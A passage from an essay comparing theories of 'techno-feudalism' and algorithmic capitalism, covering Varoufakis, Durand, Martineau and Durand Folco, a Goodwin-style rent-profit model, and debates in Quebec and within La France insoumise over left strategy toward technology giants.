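Varoufakis concedes that history isn't going backwards, that data is not the new land, and that a company renting out server space or selling chatbot subscriptions is selling an ordinary commodity. His case now depends on services that nobody buys, such as a search result or Alexa's advice about which bicycle to get. He argues that the cloud capital behind these services makes nothing for sale, but lets its owner take up to 40 percent of the price of a bicycle that somebody else made.

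Morozov had treated search results as commodities that Google produces, and Varoufakis is right to object that users don't buy them. But advertisers do buy something from Google, which Martineau and Durand Folco say is a prediction of users' behaviour. Varoufakis's objection is therefore stronger against Morozov than against them.

Varoufakis's account of competition affects all three. Toyota beat General Motors with lower prices and better cars, whereas TikTok doesn't win users from Instagram by charging less. Varoufakis calls this second kind of competition rivalry and says it existed long before capitalism, as between monasteries and lords, or between the Hanseatic League and Danish kings. If he is right, the race to put voice assistants in people's kitchens is poor evidence of capitalism.

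The distinction works less well for cloud computing and AI subscriptions, where price matters. Varoufakis himself describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek undercut ChatGPT. He predicts that such pressure will push AI firms to stop selling subscriptions and collect cloud rent instead.

Varoufakis also has difficulty accounting for cloud computing. Morozov says that Amazon makes most of its money by renting computing power to other businesses. Varoufakis replies that customers such as Uber and Airbnb use it to run their own cloud capital, so the arrangement is a joint venture in collecting rent. But he also mentions that Amazon's 2025 outage hit banks and the language-learning app Duolingo, which are hard to describe as partners in such a venture. Varoufakis (2026) is more convincing in *Can we escape AI slavery*, where he says that AI start-ups can't do without the largest cloud companies,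 which gives those companies great influence over them. But the cloud companies can have that influence and still be selling a commodity.

Varoufakis describes Uber more grimly than Durand does. In his account, the app offers reluctant drivers better fares until they rely on it, and encourages them to borrow for a better car. Then it lowers their pay, most of all just before a debt repayment is due. He concludes that drivers' freedom to quit is only formal. Martineau and Durand Folco could accept all of this, because Marx said much the same about wage workers.

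Varoufakis's point about unpaid work more directly challenges their use of Fraser, who argues that capitalism has always relied on unpaid care. In *Quantity to Quality*, an interview in New Left Review, Varoufakis replies that a carer at home supports the economy but doesn't directly produce capital. He says a textile manufacturer who wanted a steam engine had to buy one from James Watt, who had to pay the workers who built it, whereas Meta's users build up its capital without pay. Martineau and Durand Folco already accept that users help to train algorithms, so they largely agree with Varoufakis about what happens but disagree about whether it is enough to make a new system.

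The restatement also contains a mathematical model, which adapts Richard Goodwin's 1967 model of the growth cycle. Let π be the rate of profit in the productive part of the economy, and ρ the cloud rent that owners collect for each dollar they spend on machines and wages. Then:

dπ/dt = α(ρ − ρ₀)

dρ/dt = β(π₀ − π)

ρ₀ and π₀ are thresholds, and α and β are positive numbers that set the speed of change. In the first equation, profits rise whenever the rate of cloud rent is above its threshold. In the second, the rate of cloud rent falls whenever profits are above their threshold. The result is a four-phase cycle: rents grow while profits fall, both grow, profits grow while rents fall, and both fall.

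If the thresholds were fixed, the cycle would repeat forever. Varoufakis predicts a long-run collapse of both profits and rents only because he argues separately that the thresholds decline as unpaid users replace paid staff. He also seems to make a slip in the appendix, where he introduces ρ₀ as the level above which profits fall and then writes an equation in which they rise. In any case, the model assumes from the start that cloud capital produces no value, so it can show what would follow from that assumption but is not evidence against people who reject it.

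### Facts and definitions

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether net investment will recover as data centres are built and whether customers can easily leave a cloud provider. In principle, researchers could also measure how much of the surplus goes to rent.

Durand proposes a test based on that last quantity. He says the system will have changed "when appropriation exceeds capitalist exploitation". Taken literally, the test can't be met, because on his own account the rents come out of the surplus that exploited workers produce. He probably means something like rents taking more than half of that surplus. But company accounts don't separate rent from profit, as Varoufakis acknowledges, so nobody knows how close the economy is to that point.

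Suppose somebody did measure it and found that owners of platforms and patents took 60 of every 100 dollars of surplus. Durand could say the economy had crossed his threshold. Varoufakis might not need so high a figure, because he argues that Adam Smith was right to announce a new commercial society in the 1770s, when Britain's feudal sector was still larger than its capitalist one.

Ouellet would still call the system capitalist, because the 100 dollars came from wage labour. Varoufakis agrees that they did, but for him capitalism also requires profit and markets to dominate. He says that the choice between a break with capitalism and an extension of it is "a matter of judgement, not calculation". Martineau and Durand Folco have the broadest definition of the four, and could probably accept a figure of 90 dollars as long as most people still had to work for somebody else to make a living.

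## Where does their argument stand in the French-language left?

Martineau and Durand Folco belong with the writers who reject the feudal label and put labour at the centre, but they have said fairly little about the label itself. Durand Folco (2022), in *Bienvenue au royaume du capital algorithmique*, mentions "techno-féodalisme" once, in a list of expressions for what the technology giants are doing to society. Others on the list are "surveillance capitalism" and "the fourth industrial revolution". He then puts forward algorithmic capital as an explanation, without arguing against any of the other names. (His title means "Welcome to the kingdom of algorithmic capital", so he evidently didn't mind a medieval image.)

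A year later, the pair separated their approach more clearly from theories of neo-feudalism and techno-feudalism, in the footnote to their 2023 article that points to Morozov's 2022 essay. They also cite Morozov in the main text, for the idea that algorithms bring in revenue by helping to produce commodities. Citing him doesn't commit them to anything he wrote afterwards, including the *Le Monde diplomatique* article that restarted the argument in France two years after the footnote.

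### The debate in Quebec

In Quebec, Martineau and Durand Folco made their argument mostly through a few left-wing publishers and magazines. Écosociété, which published their book, is known for its titles on ecology and social justice. *Relations* ran Durand Folco's 2022 article in an issue on the power of the technology giants. The magazine belongs to the Centre justice et foi, a Montreal centre with Jesuit roots. The two have also written for the socialist journal *Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme*.

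In spring 2024, *Relations* asked two pairs of Écosociété authors whether people were objecting to ChatGPT for the right reasons. The exchange, *ChatGPT* (2024), set Eric Martin and Sébastien Mussi, who teach philosophy at Quebec colleges, against Martineau and Durand Folco.

Martin and Mussi grant that plagiarism, unequal access and biased answers are real problems, but they think it is much worse that "the system" is colonising ordinary life, an idea they take from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In their view, a child becomes fully human by learning a language and a culture from other people, and schools damage this process when they put machines between the child and those people. They want to halt the computerisation of schools until somebody proves beyond doubt that it has major teaching benefits. After that, they want to unplug "the capitalist machines".

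Martineau and Durand Folco object to ChatGPT mainly because of its effects on work, inequality and the environment. Employers expect more output from staff who use it, and workers who can pay for the best version gain an advantage over those who can't. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also hired a contractor, Sama, whose Kenyan workers earned less than two dollars an hour labelling violent text, and several of them later developed post-traumatic stress.

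Most of Martineau and Durand Folco's objections to a school chatbot would disappear if it were publicly owned and made by well-paid workers, ran on clean electricity and kept no data, but Martin and Mussi would still want it out of the classroom.

None of the four mentions feudalism, and Martin and Mussi also blame capitalism. Ouellet, the pair's harshest Quebec critic, calls the system capitalist too. So in these exchanges Martineau and Durand Folco had to defend their account of capitalism, but not the claim that the system is capitalist.

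### Lordon and La France insoumise

In France, the argument over the feudal label is also about La France insoumise (LFI), the radical left movement Jean-Luc Mélenchon founded in 2016. LFI narrowly missed the run-off of the 2022 presidential election with 22 percent of the vote. Cédric Durand holds the economics chair at its think tank, the La Boétie Institute. According to Delamangue's *Mélenchon and Technofeudalism* (2026), a host at one of the institute's events asked Mélenchon whether his own theory of "tributary capitalism" was close to Durand's thesis. Mélenchon said it was, and called Durand one of the movement's key intellectual references.

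Mélenchon's theory starts from the fact that people in cities can't live without networks such as electricity, transport and the internet. Whoever owns a network can charge for access. Mélenchon calls this charge a tribute, and gives France's privately managed motorways as an example. He sees the main conflict in society as one between the people, who need the networks, and an oligarchy that owns them.

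In October 2025, the philosopher and economist Frédéric Lordon published an essay asking whether LFI is anticapitalist. Novak (2026), in *Is France Unbowed Anticapitalist?*, sums up his answer as "not yet, and perhaps not seriously". According to Delamangue, Lordon regrets that LFI talks about the people instead of workers and so neglects production. The editors of Contretemps, introducing Durand's reply to Morozov and Lordon, report a further fear that the feudal hypothesis lets the left settle for a break with one form of capitalism instead of with capitalism itself.

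For example, a government that saw Google as a feudal lord might split it into ten competing search companies and consider the problem solved. All ten would still employ workers, sell advertising and pay shareholders.

Durand partly accepts this. Morozov had raised a similar worry, that attacks on techno-feudalism would end up making capitalism look good, and Durand called the argument valid but very weak next to the challenges that technology poses. (Antoine Salles-Papou, who directs the La Boétie Institute's training school, answered Lordon at length on LFI's behalf.)

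Durand keeps the concept for a political reason. He thinks it draws attention to how technology firms are taking over things that states need in order to govern. His examples include the software company Palantir's growing role in combining American government data, and plans by firms such as Amazon and Walmart to issue their own currencies. He argues that if this continues, political institutions will soon be irrelevant and the anticapitalist left will have no strategy available. An elected left government might no longer control the data or the money it needs to carry out its programme.

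### Durand's case for an alliance

Durand had already set out what the left should do about this in *Le techno-féodalisme est un Léviathan de pacotille* ("Techno-feudalism is a tinpot Leviathan"). He begins with Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, where Elon Musk and the heads of Meta, Amazon and Google had places close to the president. That day, Trump revoked a rule that required developers of risky AI systems to share their safety tests with the government. He also created the Department of Government Efficiency under Musk and gave it access to every federal agency's unclassified data and a role in reforming government hiring. Durand concludes that the firms were escaping public supervision and beginning to supervise the civil service themselves.

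He doesn't think technology makes this inevitable. The Chinese state can still make its technology firms follow its development goals, and in 2021 American authorities stopped Libra, Facebook's plan for its own currency.

Durand takes his strategy from Mao Zedong's 1937 essay *On Contradiction*. Mao argued that when an imperialist power attacks a country, its classes can unite for a time and treat their own conflicts as secondary. Durand still considers the conflict between capital and labour the principal one, but he thinks opposition to the American technology firms may soon have to come first, because winning that fight would be a precondition for winning the larger one.

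He therefore proposes an "anti-techno-feudal front" that would include the left, other democratic forces and even "fractions of capital" that have broken with the technology giants. It would pursue a "non-aligned" digital policy, protecting alternatives to American services and promoting technical cooperation between countries. Within the United States, it would seek to break up the giants. In his 2020 book, however, he opposed breaking up the largest platforms.

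Durand acknowledges the risks. Capital is so intertwined across industries and countries that he can't say which businesses would join. He also recalls that when poorer countries tried to develop behind protective barriers, local business owners often failed to invest and extracted money from the state. Because officials could capture the new public agencies for their own benefit, he wants popular checks on their spending.

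### Delamangue's objections

Louis Delamangue published his criticism in *Armes de la critique*, a journal linked to the far-left party Révolution Permanente, and an English translation followed in September 2026. He objects to both the theory of rent and the alliance.

Delamangue argues that when a serf worked on the lord's fields, the rent was itself the exploitation, whereas under capitalism rent is only a deduction from surplus value. Durand already agrees, so this is a stronger objection to Mélenchon, who writes that the price of access to a network no longer depends on exploited labour.

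Delamangue has a better argument against Durand about political power. After the Congo became independent in 1960, the Belgian mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga helped finance the secession of Katanga province. It paid for mercenaries and gave its mining taxes to the breakaway government. Delamangue calls this imperialism and sees nothing feudal in it. If a mining company could do that and remain capitalist, Musk's role in a government department is poor evidence of a new system. Delamangue thinks a new system would require exploitation itself to be political as well as economic.

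By that standard, Martineau and Durand Folco's example of the Kivu miner working at gunpoint is a more awkward case than anything at Google. Delamangue would probably call it imperialism again, but he would then have to explain why forced labour at the start of a supply chain doesn't count.

On strategy, Delamangue asks whether the left is supposed to count Bernard Arnault, head of the luxury group LVMH, as an ally. He compares Durand's front to the French Communist Party's 1970s call to focus on breaking up monopolies, and expects it to lead to a truce with employers that nobody knows how to end. He sees no need for such allies, because the share of wage earners in the French workforce has grown from about 70 percent in 1960 to around 88 percent.

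Delamangue exaggerates when he says that Durand would have the left abandon class struggle. Durand still treats the conflict between capital and labour as the main one, and Delamangue himself quotes him proposing that the state take seats on the technology firms' boards only if nationalising the firms proves impossible. Delamangue also ignores the warnings that Durand attached to the alliance. But he is right about the truce, because Durand doesn't say how the left would know that the fight against the technology giants was over, and by then the local firms the left had protected would be richer and harder to confront.

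### Would another label change the programme?

Martineau and Durand Folco don't appear to have taken a public position on this French quarrel, but their programme has much in common with Durand's.

In his 2022 article, Durand Folco combines action from below with reform from above. From below, he wants unions in Amazon's warehouses, free software, platform co-operatives and digital commons (resources like Wikipedia that their users run together). He admits that such alternatives struggle, for almost the same reason Durand gives for people staying with Google: a service with few users gathers too little data to match it.

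Durand Folco therefore thinks that local alternatives need help from the state. He welcomes antitrust action and European privacy law, but says they would leave capitalism in place, regulated by the state. To get beyond it, he argues, a society would have to change who owns the "(algorithmic) means of production" and replace part of the market with commons or democratic planning. He thinks algorithms, used in moderation, could help with the planning. His example is Barcelona, which adopted a policy of "technological sovereignty" to democratise the city's computer systems, resist Airbnb and Uber, and support digital commons.

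Durand Folco later told Berthier that society should also shrink the digital sphere through "technosobriété", a principle of collective self-limitation. People would keep equipment longer instead of constantly updating it, and stop using digital tools where they aren't essential. He said he and Martineau aren't against technology and expect even a post-capitalist society to use AI for some purposes, after public debate about which ones. This puts them closer to Martin and Mussi than the argument over ChatGPT suggests, although they would negotiate limits, whereas Martin and Mussi would start by unplugging.

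Durand also wants ecological restraint and public planning. His 2025 essay refers to an "ecological imperative of parsimony", and his book *Beyond Techno-Feudalism* is subtitled *The Path to Cyber-Ecosocialism*. His programme differs from Durand Folco's more in scale than in these aims. Durand thinks mainly about states and groups of states, while Durand Folco's examples are mostly unions, co-operatives and a city.

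The label matters most for the choice of allies. For example, a supermarket chain might pay Amazon for cloud computing. If the payment is a tribute that reduces the chain's profits, as Durand's theory implies, its owners have a reason to join a front against Amazon. On Martineau and Durand Folco's theory, the same chain probably tracks its customers and uses software to speed up its own staff, which makes it a much less attractive ally. They haven't drawn this conclusion about Durand's front, but it follows fairly naturally from their book.

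However, their theory would only partly support Delamangue's strategy, which relies on a working class of people who sell their labour for a living. Martineau and Durand Folco also count unpaid users and people running a household as part of algorithmic labour, so their potential movement is nearly as broad as Mélenchon's "people".

The techno-feudal label doesn't settle even the question of alliances. Mao's example was a war against imperialism, in which the struggle against feudal rule was secondary. In *Beyond techno-feudalism*, Smyrnaios (2026) proposes "digital imperialism" instead, and someone who preferred that name could defend Durand's front even more easily. The French Communists, in Delamangue's own comparison, wanted to concentrate on monopolies but didn't think that feudalism had returned.

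Durand's most recent dispute is about strategy and doesn't involve the techno-feudal label. In *Une politique « écosocialiste » sans affrontement avec l'UE ?*, Kouvélakis (2026) criticised his idea that a left government could carry out an ecosocialist policy without confronting financial markets and the European Union's institutions. In November, Durand, Kouvélakis and Bernard (2026) discussed on the podcast *Gauche 2027* how such a government should respond to resistance from capital if LFI wins the presidency in 2027, a question it would face whether it called Google feudal or capitalist.
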